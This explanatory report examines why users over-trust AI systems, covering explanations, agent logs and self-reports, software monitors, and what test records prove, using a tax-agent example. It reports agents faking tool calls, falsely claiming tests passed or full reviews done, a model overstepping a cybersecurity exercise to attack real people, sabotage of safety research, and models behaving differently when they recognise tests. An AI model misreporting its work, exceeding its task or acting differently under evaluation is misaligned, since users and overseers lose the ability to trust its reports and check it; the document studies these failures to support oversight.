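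Faithful explanations still misled people. Participants first classified 15 tweets on their own, then saw them again with the program's classifications. When the most accurate program was wrong, participants who had been right switched to its answer 6% of the time without highlights, 17% with random highlights and 36% with faithful ones. These percentages come from few cases, because this program made only about one mistake in each set of 15 tweets. But the result makes sense, because highlighting the words that led the program to a wrong answer may lead the reader to the same answer. In questionnaires, people reported slightly less trust in this program when it gave explanations, although they followed its errors more often.

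Faithfulness is harder to test in language models. In their experiments, Steyvers and colleagues asked the model to explain its multiple-choice answers only after it had chosen them, so the explanations could not have produced the answers. Reasoning models write out their reasoning first and can use it to reach the answer, but they may leave out something that affected the result.

Researchers at Anthropic tested two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to questions, such as a remark suggesting a particular answer, and looked at cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may differ for current models. The results still show that a model can write a plausible chain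 of reasoning that leaves out why its answer changed.

How much it matters that an agent's explanation matches its actual method depends on what the user wants to know. Joan can check whether her taxable benefits are $19,800 with a correct calculation, however the agent found the number. But to judge whether the agent will get next year's figure right, she needs to know how it actually found this one. If it multiplied her benefits by a flat 85% and then wrote an explanation based on the official worksheet, it would mislead her about its method.

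### Explanations that are cheap to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, defend explanations despite their poor results in earlier experiments. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. In many of those experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task, so people who found the task too much trouble had little reason to check it.

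They tested this idea with mazes in five studies of 731 people in total. Each maze had four possible exits, and participants had to find the one reachable from the start. A simulated AI, which was right 80% of the time, suggested an exit. Some participants also saw the suggested route drawn on the maze. If the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

The drawn routes reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes, at 50 squares wide. In small and medium mazes, people accepted wrong suggestions about equally often with and without a drawn route. This fits the theory, because following a line through a large maze is much easier than solving it, while a small maze is easy to solve anyway. Routes also reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check, and a drawn line was easier to use than written directions such as "left, up, right, up". People also checked more carefully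 when the researchers paid more for right answers, so overreliance depended partly on incentives.

The results support explanations that let users see when an answer is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues designed the mazes so that every wrong answer came with a visible error. A route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall therefore proves that the exit is right. ChatGPT's paragraphs about South America, however, could accompany a wrong answer without containing any visible error.

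Parts of a tax return can work like the maze. Joan's agent could show the calculation for her benefits instead of linking to the rule. Half her benefits plus her other income comes to $52,000, which is $18,000 above the $34,000 threshold for a single person. The worksheet takes 85% of that $18,000, or $15,300, and adds $4,500, for a total of $19,800. Joan could check this with a calculator in a minute and see that a final figure of $20,400 did not match the lines above it. The agent could also sort the receipt images by amount, which would put the two pictures of the $310 receipt next to each other.

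Other parts of the tax return can't be checked so easily. If the agent decides that Joan's new piano stool is a business expense, she would have to understand tax law to check its reasons. An explanation makes an answer easy to check only when recognising a good answer is easier than producing one.

### Making people think first

Designers can also make people slow down before they accept an answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on "cognitive forcing functions", features that push people to think, such as a delay before the AI's explanation appears. These features reduced overreliance on wrong advice but also made people follow right advice less often. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose designs by customer ratings might well drop the most effective ones.

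Similarly, asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice gives them a view of their own to compare with it. However, this doesn't prevent overreliance. Participants in the experiments by Fregosi and colleagues and by Li and colleagues all answered first, and misleading confidence scores still affected them. Neither experiment included a group who saw the advice first, so we can't tell how much worse participants would have done without answering first.

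Joan won't prepare a whole return herself first, but estimating one expense might work. Before showing the total, the agent could ask her roughly how much she spent on her piano lessons. If she remembered about $900 and the total was $1,210, she would have a reason to look at the receipts.

### Adapting explanations to the user's trust

If explanations make people follow an AI more often, they should most help people who follow it too little. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with laypeople answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. Each session had 30 problems. For each problem, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's advice and confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

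These ratings predicted how people would treat the next piece of advice. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

The researchers then had the AI give reasons for its answer only when the user's trust was below 5, and reasons its answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. The main measure was total inappropriate reliance, which is the rate of accepting wrong advice plus the rate of rejecting right advice, in cases where the user and the AI initially disagreed. When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced this total by 9% to 38%, depending on the task and on whether the AI was overconfident. When trust was high, counter-arguments reduced it by 19% to 36%. People's final answers also became more accurate. Each group was small,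 with 30 laypeople or 20 doctors.

Showing the same explanations all the time worked less well, and always showing supporting ones made the doctors less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who saw every explanation also saw many misleading ones and stopped taking them seriously. A ten-second pause before the final answer also reduced overreliance when trust was high. A message that the AI was "thinking" didn't help people with low trust. That is reassuring, because the simulated AI wasn't doing any extra thinking.

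The method also worked with a real language model, a small version of Llama 3.1. At moments of low or high trust, people's accuracy rose from 58.4% to 67.8%. When trust was high, they still accepted 42.4% of the wrong advice that contradicted their own first choice, down from 56.4%.

One weakness of the method is that it responds to the user's trust and not to the chance that the answer is wrong. If an AI is almost always right, a user with a trust rating of 9 may be well calibrated, and a list of doubts could lead her to reject a right answer. Srinivasan and Thomason accept that high trust may be less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate than the user. The alternative is to respond to the model's confidence. Bansal and colleagues had tried this by also giving reasons for the AI's second choice whenever its confidence in the first was low. People then agreed less with its uncertain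 recommendations, but their final answers did not become significantly more accurate. They may have become suspicious of the AI without knowing the right answer themselves.

A system would also have to know how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer this from the AI's recent successes and failures and other features of the session, but none of their methods reliably identified moments of high or low trust. An assistant could ask for a rating after every task, as they did, but their participants learned the right answer before each rating, while Joan would be rating an agent whose mistakes she had never seen.

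## Showing what an agent did: logs, summaries and self-reports

Joan could find the duplicated receipt if she saw that her agent had opened two files showing the same $310. A confidence score or a link to a tax rule would not show her that. The software that runs the agent records every file the agent opens. But before she signs, Joan sees only a short list of steps, and she doesn't know whether the software recorded it or the agent wrote it.

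### Plan, action log and self-report

Besides an action log and a self-report, an agent can leave a stated plan, in which it writes what it is going to do, such as "I'll read the receipts, add them up and fill in the form". The log consists of tool calls, which are individual uses of a tool, such as opening a file or running a command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) point out in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* that the log is the only one of these three records that the agent doesn't write itself.

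A plan can reveal early that the agent has misunderstood the task, but it isn't evidence that the agent has done anything. A log is good evidence that an action took place, but it doesn't prove that the action achieved its purpose. For example, the log entry for Joan's form proves that the agent typed $1,210, but that number is wrong. A self-report is the weakest evidence of the three, since an agent can write "I checked for duplicates" whether or not it did.

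Even a log is good evidence only if the agent can't tamper with it. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which agents expected a grader to read their transcripts. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls (cited in Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*).

Agents' displays often mix recorded actions with text describing them, so users can mistake a description for a record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who asked an agent to order a pizza and then added two side dishes. The text on the screen reported three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two.

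### How much a self-report leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the records from 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents for their own work. The sessions contained 355,942 tool calls. To measure how much of this work the self-reports left out, the researchers matched each claim in a report to at most one action in the log:

> omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim refers to ÷ all logged actions)

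Suppose Joan's agent makes 20 tool calls. It opens 15 pictures of receipts, runs one calculation and makes four entries on her tax form. Its self-report contains two claims, "I added up your receipts" and "I entered the total as business expenses". They refer to two of the 20 actions, so omission is 1 − 2/20, or 0.9. The 18 missing actions include opening both pictures of the $310 receipt.

Average omission in the real sessions was 0.906, so a report referred to about one action in eleven. When the researchers gave a language model only the report and asked it to reconstruct which kinds of action the log contained, it scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

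High omission was unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report contained four claims. The counting method also makes reports look less informative than they are. "I updated all twelve test files" may describe twelve actions, but it is counted as covering one at most because it is a single claim. Many of the omitted actions may also be trivial, such as opening a file and finding nothing useful in it.

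More worryingly, reports were about as incomplete when the work had gone badly as when it had gone well. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher than in other sessions. A reader therefore can't tell from how little a report includes whether the work will need correcting.

### Reports that drift towards the plan

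Agents often depart from their plans. Those in the study left an average of 28% of their planned steps undone. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined whether an agent's self-report described its plan or what it had done. They reduced the plan, log and report to sequences of action types, such as reading, writing and running a command, and calculated how much of the report's sequence appeared in the plan and how much in the log.

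Suppose an agent plans to read some code, change it and run a test. It reads and changes the code twice but never runs the test. It then reports that it read the code, changed it and ran the test. All three reported steps appear in the plan in that order, but only two appear in the log. The report's score is 3/3 − 2/3, or about 0.33. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

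The median score was zero, so the typical report was no closer to the plan than to the log. But scores tended to rise as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. In the sessions with the greatest departures, the report was typically closer to the plan than to what the agent had done.

Part of this pattern may come from how the score works. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, and the report cannot match the plan better than it matches the log. The score can be positive only when the agent has departed from the plan, so it could rise with departures even if agents ignored their plans when writing reports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also caution that their result doesn't show that the agents intended to mislead or that the reports were wrong about outcomes.

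### How often self-reports are wrong

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims had no support in the log. Simple rules matched some claims to actions, and a language model judged the rest. This method classed 35.3% of claims as unsupported. The researchers then checked 99 of the model's judgements by hand and agreed with only 56% of them. Cohen's kappa was 0.185, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers found support for 36% of these claims, compared with 67% for the model.

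They therefore drew no conclusions from the 35.3%. Their study measures how much self-reports leave out, but it can't establish how often the claims are false. The hand-checked claims include some clear failures. In one, the agent reported "All tests pass" when it had searched the test files but never run a test.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) later checked reports from the same collection of sessions by hand. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, they found that 162 of 435 reports (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the records supported. The earlier figure was a share of claims, not reports, so this result doesn't confirm it.

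Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them, to find out what kinds of false claims agents make. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing real work. One agent reported that its new version of a program was running and "healthy". A user who looked in the log would have found a successful health check, but it was for the old version.

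False claims can be even more common when a task is long and tedious. Smyth and colleagues asked agents based on 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. In 774 of 1,140 runs (68%), the agent left at least one file unopened. The agent claimed a full review in 53% of these incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in 27%, and admitted it in 20%.

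A user who relied on an agent's claim of a full review would have been right at most 47% of the time. Agents made the claim falsely in 409 runs and opened every file in only 366, and they may not have claimed a full review in all 366. The researchers deliberately made the tasks demanding, so this percentage may not apply to easier work. The false claims hid real problems, since agents that made them missed 58% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file.

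An agent's admission of failure may be more reliable than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests whether coding agents can build other agents. In two of its tasks, nine final reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for appearing to finish a task, though they didn't test this. If so, a user should check a claim of success more carefully than an admission of failure.

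### Why a reasonable-looking process misleads

Users who doubt an agent's self-report can look at the steps it took instead. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues examined how well this works in three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. The most common mistake, which happened six times, was estimating the youth ticket price after failing to find it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer.

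The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished task. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with an annotated text and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The comparison is rough because each design came with different tasks. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable, and one wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical".

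The steps can be logical even when the answer is wrong. To compare aquarium tickets, an agent should look up the prices, multiply them by the number of visits and subtract the cost of the passes. That outline is the same whether the agent found the youth price or guessed it. An outline can show that the agent skipped a step, as when one participant noticed that it had never checked whether a reviewer had children, but not that it did a step badly. If an agent nearly always chooses a sensible method, seeing one is hardly any evidence that a particular answer is right.

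For the third study, the researchers built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked each one to the relevant step. Each of the 12 participants judged some finished tasks with the standard display and others with the new one. The table gives the differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data. A value of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

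| Measure | Standard display | New interface | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 |

People found errors faster with the new interface but were about as accurate as before, with 37 correct judgements out of 48 instead of 35. This gain in speed applies only when participants correctly rejected an answer, and the gain across all tasks was smaller (−0.29). All these estimates are uncertain because there were so few participants. The true effect on confidence in wrong answers could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

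The change in confidence matters because people can use their own doubts to decide what to check again. With the standard display, participants were 1.4 points more confident when they accepted a right answer than when they accepted a wrong one, but with the new interface they were about equally confident in both cases. The researchers suspect that green check marks may have contributed. These appeared beside requirements the agent had recorded as met, even when the agent was wrong.

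### The dilemma of length and selection

A full log usually contains the evidence a user needs, but it is too long to read. In a set of 100 coding sessions that researchers used to test monitoring software, the records averaged about 54,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), roughly as much text as a short novel. A summary is easier to read, but whoever or whatever writes it may leave out the detail that matters.

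Shortening the log isn't enough. The 15 lines showing which receipts Joan's agent opened could become "opened 15 pictures of receipts", which is accurate but leaves out that two of the pictures show the same receipt. A useful summary would show her those two and omit the other 13.

*HANSEL* (2026), a paper on ways to check web agents, points out that when a display separates web pages from the agent's steps, users also have to work out which information the agent used at each step. Checking takes time even for experts. *Waypoint* (2026) cites a study in which checking took up 22.4% of session time.

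### Software that picks out the decisions worth checking

One response to the dilemma is to have software read the whole log and show the user only the decisions that matter. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested language models as monitors. They took 100 real coding sessions in which a user had objected to something the agent did, and cut off each record before the objection. The monitor had to identify the decision that most needed the user's confirmation and cite the evidence for it.

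Eight models read the records in their original form and cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of the sessions, depending on the model. The researchers then used a program to group each user request in the records with the actions and replies that followed. Every model improved, to between 37% and 61%.

A monitor must also avoid unnecessary alarms. Sun and colleagues gave three of the models 50 sessions that contained a decision worth checking and 50 that did not. The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio of an alarm.

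| Monitor | Record | Alarms when a decision needed checking | Alarms when none did | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Original | 90% | 88% | 1.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Organised | 94% | 84% | 1.12 |
| Kimi K3 | Original | 50% | 40% | 1.25 |
| Kimi K3 | Organised | 58% | 30% | 1.93 |
| GLM-5.3 | Original | 46% | 36% | 1.28 |
| GLM-5.3 | Organised | 54% | 16% | 3.38 |

Organising the records helped all three monitors, especially GLM-5.3, but users would still face much the same dilemma. GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alarm in almost every session, so its users would have to check nearly everything. GLM-5.3 raised far fewer unnecessary alarms but missed 46% of the sessions that needed attention.

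More detailed logs probably wouldn't have prevented these monitors' mistakes. Sun and colleagues examined the cases in which the three models failed to identify the right decision. In every case, the necessary evidence was in the record the model had read, but the model failed to recognise its importance.

The researchers also added their review method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ran it on five tasks, once with the method and once without for each. In one task, Codex had to verify a connection to an online service. All four checks passed, but they used a stored reply and never contacted the service. Codex reported that the connection had passed verification when it ran without the review, but that the live connection remained unverified when it ran with it. The method also exposed the main problem in the other four tasks, but one run per task is too few to tell how often it would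 do so.

Sun and colleagues didn't test whether people judge an agent's work more accurately when they see a monitor's findings. They may not, since the experiment with the checklist interface showed that a display can point people to relevant evidence and make them more confident without making them much more accurate.

Software does better at the narrower job of comparing a self-report with the log. Yang and colleagues built a checker that examines each claim in a report. It found 87% of the claims that human annotators had marked as unfaithful, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same underlying model, when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims, found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. The researchers warn that their annotations may share some of the checker's errors, which would make the checker look more accurate than it is.

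A checker like this can examine only the claims in the report. Joan's agent did add up her receipts, so the checker could approve the sentence "I added up your receipts" without detecting that the agent had counted one receipt twice.

### Trust without seeing everything

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 63% expressed doubt that agents were doing what they claimed, and 58% asked for lasting information or audit logs. However, 42% said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of limited time, fatigue or too much information. A log can still be useful after something goes wrong, even if nobody reads it every day.

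One interviewee trusted his tool but added, "that doesn't mean it does what it claims to". Others trusted agents because they had used them for some time, because their employer provided safeguards, or because the agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer that limits what the agent can reach. The study recorded these reasons but didn't test whether the trust was well placed.

A sandbox is a good reason to trust an agent not to damage files outside it, but not to assume that the agent's work is correct or even that the agent will stick to its task. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent stayed inside the workspace but changed other projects too.

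Joan has a similar safeguard if her agent can't file a return until she signs it. She can then trust the agent not to send the tax authority anything she hasn't approved, but the safeguard doesn't make the expense total more likely to be right. A separate program that blocked the return whenever two receipts had the same date, shop and amount would give her more reason to trust the total, even if she never opened the log.

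## Inferring future behaviour from past behaviour

Suppose an accountant goes through the complete logs of Joan's two earlier returns and finds every figure correct. Joan now knows how her agent behaved in those years. She still has to infer how it behaved on the new return, where it counted one receipt twice. A track record or a test result helps a user only through an inference of this kind:

1. The system did well in earlier cases.
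2. The next case is like them.
3. The system has not changed since.
4. It behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.
5. It will therefore probably do well in the next case.

The argument is inductive, so true premises make the conclusion probable but not certain. Its probability depends partly on the number of earlier cases.

### How much a clean record proves

A system with no failures so far may still have a substantial failure rate. Suppose it fails in a share p of cases, and the cases are independent, so that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that it gets through n uses without failing is:

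> P(no failures in n uses) = (1 − p)ⁿ

The higher p is, the more surprising a clean record becomes. Statisticians often draw the line at a chance of 5%. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence:

> upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 30 uses without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 9.5%, because a system that failed at that rate would still have about a 5% chance of completing 30 uses without a failure.

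The limit is roughly 3 divided by n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, who might otherwise take a complication rate of zero to mean that an operation is safe.

| Uses without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Shortcut (3 ÷ n) |
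|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

With two correct returns, Joan's limit is 78%. To get it below 1% from her own experience, she would need 299 correct returns in a row, which would take 299 years at one return a year. With pooled records in which the agent got 990 of its last 1,000 returns right, the limit is about 1.7%.

The limit is not an estimate of the failure rate, so it doesn't mean that an agent with two good returns probably gets most returns wrong. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that people should combine a clean record with whatever else they know, and warn that using a deliberately cautious limit in later decisions can backfire.

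Suppose half the tax agents on the market get 1% of returns wrong and the other half get 20% wrong, and Joan doesn't know which kind she has. Before she uses hers, the chance that it gets a return wrong is 10.5%. By Bayes' rule, two correct returns reduce that chance to 8.5%, and 30 would reduce it to about 1%. After two returns, her estimate still depends mostly on the market figures, so she needs those to be accurate.

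The formula also assumes that the uses are independent and that someone would have noticed any failure. Thirty tax returns with the same simple wage slip are closer to one independent use than to 30.

### Whether the next case is like the earlier ones

People choose what to ask an AI system, so they have to judge which tasks resemble the ones it has already done well. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, called the way people do this the human generalisation function. It gives a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly after she has seen its answer to another. They measured how far the answer changes her mind:

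> change in belief = belief about question B after seeing the answer to A − belief about B before

Survey respondents estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, literature and arithmetic.

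For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. To find pairs that mattered, Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would change their minds. BERT predicted that people revise their beliefs 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. A right answer to a basic question about colour does little to raise people's confidence in the model's knowledge of chemistry, but a wrong answer is more likely to change it.

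Predicting future behaviour from past behaviour is sensible with people, since someone who can't answer an easy question is unlikely to answer a hard one. It worked less well with Llama-2 70B, one of the models in the study. The model calculated an economic quantity correctly, then got a basic sum wrong. It also tracked which positions three footballers were playing, then failed a problem with nearly the same wording. Respondents who saw it answer the first question of each pair correctly became more confident that it would get the second right.

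A more capable model can therefore give worse results. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The user asks the first model only arithmetic questions, and all its answers are right. She assumes the second can do all mathematics, and if she asks it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable calculus questions, a third of its answers are wrong.

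Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models. Of these, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best for users who would act on an answer they thought more than 50% likely to be right, and worst for users who required 99%. But the scores at 99% differed very little (0.379 for GPT-4 and at most 0.392 for any other model, on a scale from 0 to 1), and the expectations came from BERT, not directly from people. The result is a reason to worry about overconfidence in capable models, but it doesn't establish how large the problem is.

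*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes one study in which people predicted GPT-4's performance only slightly better than chance, and another in which people's predictions became less reliable as systems became more capable.

### Being right every time

Those studies used models that are now old. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants that changed details such as names, clause order or picture layout. Every model answered every question six times.

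The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers then estimated how often a model would get a whole group of four questions right across 16 attempts, four at each question. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on whole groups. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed it by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on whole groups.

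If GPT-6.2 Astra's 16 attempts had been independent, it would have passed only about 70% of the groups (0.978 to the 16th power). It did better because its failures tended to be on the same questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it got right only some of the time. Asking a model the same question 30 times is therefore weaker evidence than asking it 30 different questions.

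Failures did not carry over much from a question to its close variants. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the groups that contained any failure, depending on the model, had it on only one of the four questions. A user who had tried the other three would have seen six right answers out of six each time and had no warning of the failure.

How difficult people found a question was also a poor guide to how well the models would answer it. Across 19 kinds of question, the models tended to do worse where people did better, with a correlation of −0.64. People made the most mistakes on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models struggled with counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. Someone who watches an agent reason correctly through the tax code will naturally expect it to handle a till receipt, but this kind of inference fails.

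Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, and the models they tested had no tools such as a calculator, so these percentages are not everyday failure rates. The results also don't show that people are more consistent. Human testers, who also worked without tools, got 90.8% of the original questions right on one try, but nobody tested them on the variants.

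### Whether the system is still the same

A track record applies only to the model version that produced it. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their test, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and sent requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A customer with a year of good results from the old model would have started getting answers from a model with no track record.

Updates often improve a model, and users who judge it by its old record are then too cautious. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 49.7% of the question groups, and its successor, Fable 5.2, passed 73.7%. A user who had learned to double-check the older model might waste time double-checking the newer one.

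Performance can also change while the model stays the same. Many models have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering, and the company behind a product may choose it. When Kelly and colleagues switched Gemini 4 Carbon from high effort to low, its score on mathematical and rule-following groups fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its score on groups that tested vision fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. If a company made this change to save money, a customer who checked a few photographs would conclude that performance had stayed the same.

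The conditions a tax agent works under also change. It may have new notes about Joan or a new program for reading receipts, or Congress may have changed the tax rules. Joan doesn't need to disregard the agent's whole record each time, since a good system is probably still good after a small update. But she can't tell how small the update was unless the company tells her or somebody repeats the tests.

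### Behaviour during tests and outside them

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise. The model went beyond the exercise and tried to attack real people unconnected to it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the unusual conditions, in which the model had internet access and the safeguards Anthropic uses on its generally released models were off. The model took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs.

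During the incident, the model had described its targets as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the model. They recreated the situation in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's working notes, indicating that the people were real and not part of the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about what it was doing.

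As the researchers added information, the model more often wrote that continuing would harm a real person and was outside its task, but its conduct didn't improve. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run they observed. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently acted against their own stated judgement in this way. The size of the gap between judgement and action depended on the question the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the person was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

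What a system says it would do is therefore poor evidence of what it will do, even when its answer is the right one. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared ways of forecasting models' behaviour on nine measures, including flattery and cheating on tasks. Models' general self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.04 with what they did. The best forecast from a model's measured history reached 0.30, which is still weak. The average behaviour of other models was the best predictor, at 0.53. Kelly and colleagues similarly found that different models tended to fail the same question in a group. So Joan might learn more from how other agents handled a return like hers than from how her own agent handled different ones.

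Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see how common such behaviour was. The table shows how often each model took the most serious unauthorised step, with older versions on the left.

| Series | Older | Newer | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos | 60% (Mythos 5) | 0.3% (Mythos 5.1) | – |
| Opus | 8% (Opus 4.8) | 1% (Opus 5) | 0% (Opus 5.5) |
| GPT | 0% (GPT-5.5) | 7% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 32% (GPT-6 Astra) |

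The clean record in the GPT row may not carry over to the next version. GPT-5.5's main stated reason for stopping was that it expected practical obstacles, which a more capable successor may be able to overcome.

The improvement in the Anthropic rows may mean that the newer models behave better or that they are better at recognising tests. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs that it was in a test of its conduct, and the later Anthropic models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better behaviour.

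A clean test record can be much weaker evidence than it looks if the system recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a system passes 300 tests, recognises 270 of them as tests, and always behaves well when it does. Those 270 were certain to go well, so only the other 30 are evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and the upper limit on its failure rate there rises from 1% to 9.5%. This is the worst case, because a system may recognise a test and still behave as it would have anyway.

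Recognising a test can also make a system look worse than it is, because a model that believes nobody is real may do things it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret. Bad conduct in an apparent simulation still deserves attention, since Mythos 5 mistakenly treated real people as simulated in July. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such conduct as important evidence either way.

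The main danger for Joan is that her agent might overstep, for example by amending an old return without asking. The agent has no obvious reason to add up receipts more carefully in a test than when it works for her, but its test scores could still mislead her because testers' receipts are often cleaner than hers.

### How far better tests help

Defenders of testing can reply that these are faults of particular tests. Testers can vary the cases, repeat each one, test every new version and use questions the developer hasn't seen, which would narrow the gap considerably. If a model fails one question in a group of four, a tester who tries one at random misses the problem three times in four, while trying all four can reveal it. If the model fails that question only one time in six, a single attempt has a 17% chance of finding the failure and four attempts have a 52% chance. Kelly and colleagues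 kept 432 of their questions private so that developers couldn't train models on them.

Tests of a model's conduct, like tests of its accuracy, need to cover varied situations. UK AISI tested whether models would sabotage safety research and found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 attempted it spontaneously. But Mythos Preview continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of an older model, Opus 4.6. Testing only for spontaneous attempts would have missed this. The institute did not consider the lack of spontaneous attempts enough to conclude that the models would never undermine safety work in real use, because the models might have recognised the tests and it had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

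According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Anthropic argued in April 2026 that its assessment would probably have detected Mythos Preview if the model had been coherently misaligned, which roughly means consistently pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The July incident doesn't refute this, because it involved a different model, and Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5 was trying too hard to finish its assigned task, not pursuing some aim of its own. But an assessment that can detect hidden aims might still miss a model that is careless about whom it harms.

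If 90% of faulty systems would also pass a test, a sound system is at most 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, times as likely to pass as a faulty one, however respectable the tester. Adding more questions of the same kind won't help if they can't reveal the fault.

Suppose testers gave the current version of Joan's agent 300 different returns from retired people with part-time jobs, including photographs of their receipts, and it got all of them right. Joan could be fairly confident that it fails on fewer than about one in 100 such returns. But if none of the 300 people had uploaded both a photograph and a scan of the same receipt, the agent could have passed every test and still counted Joan's receipt twice.

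## What users learn from their own experience

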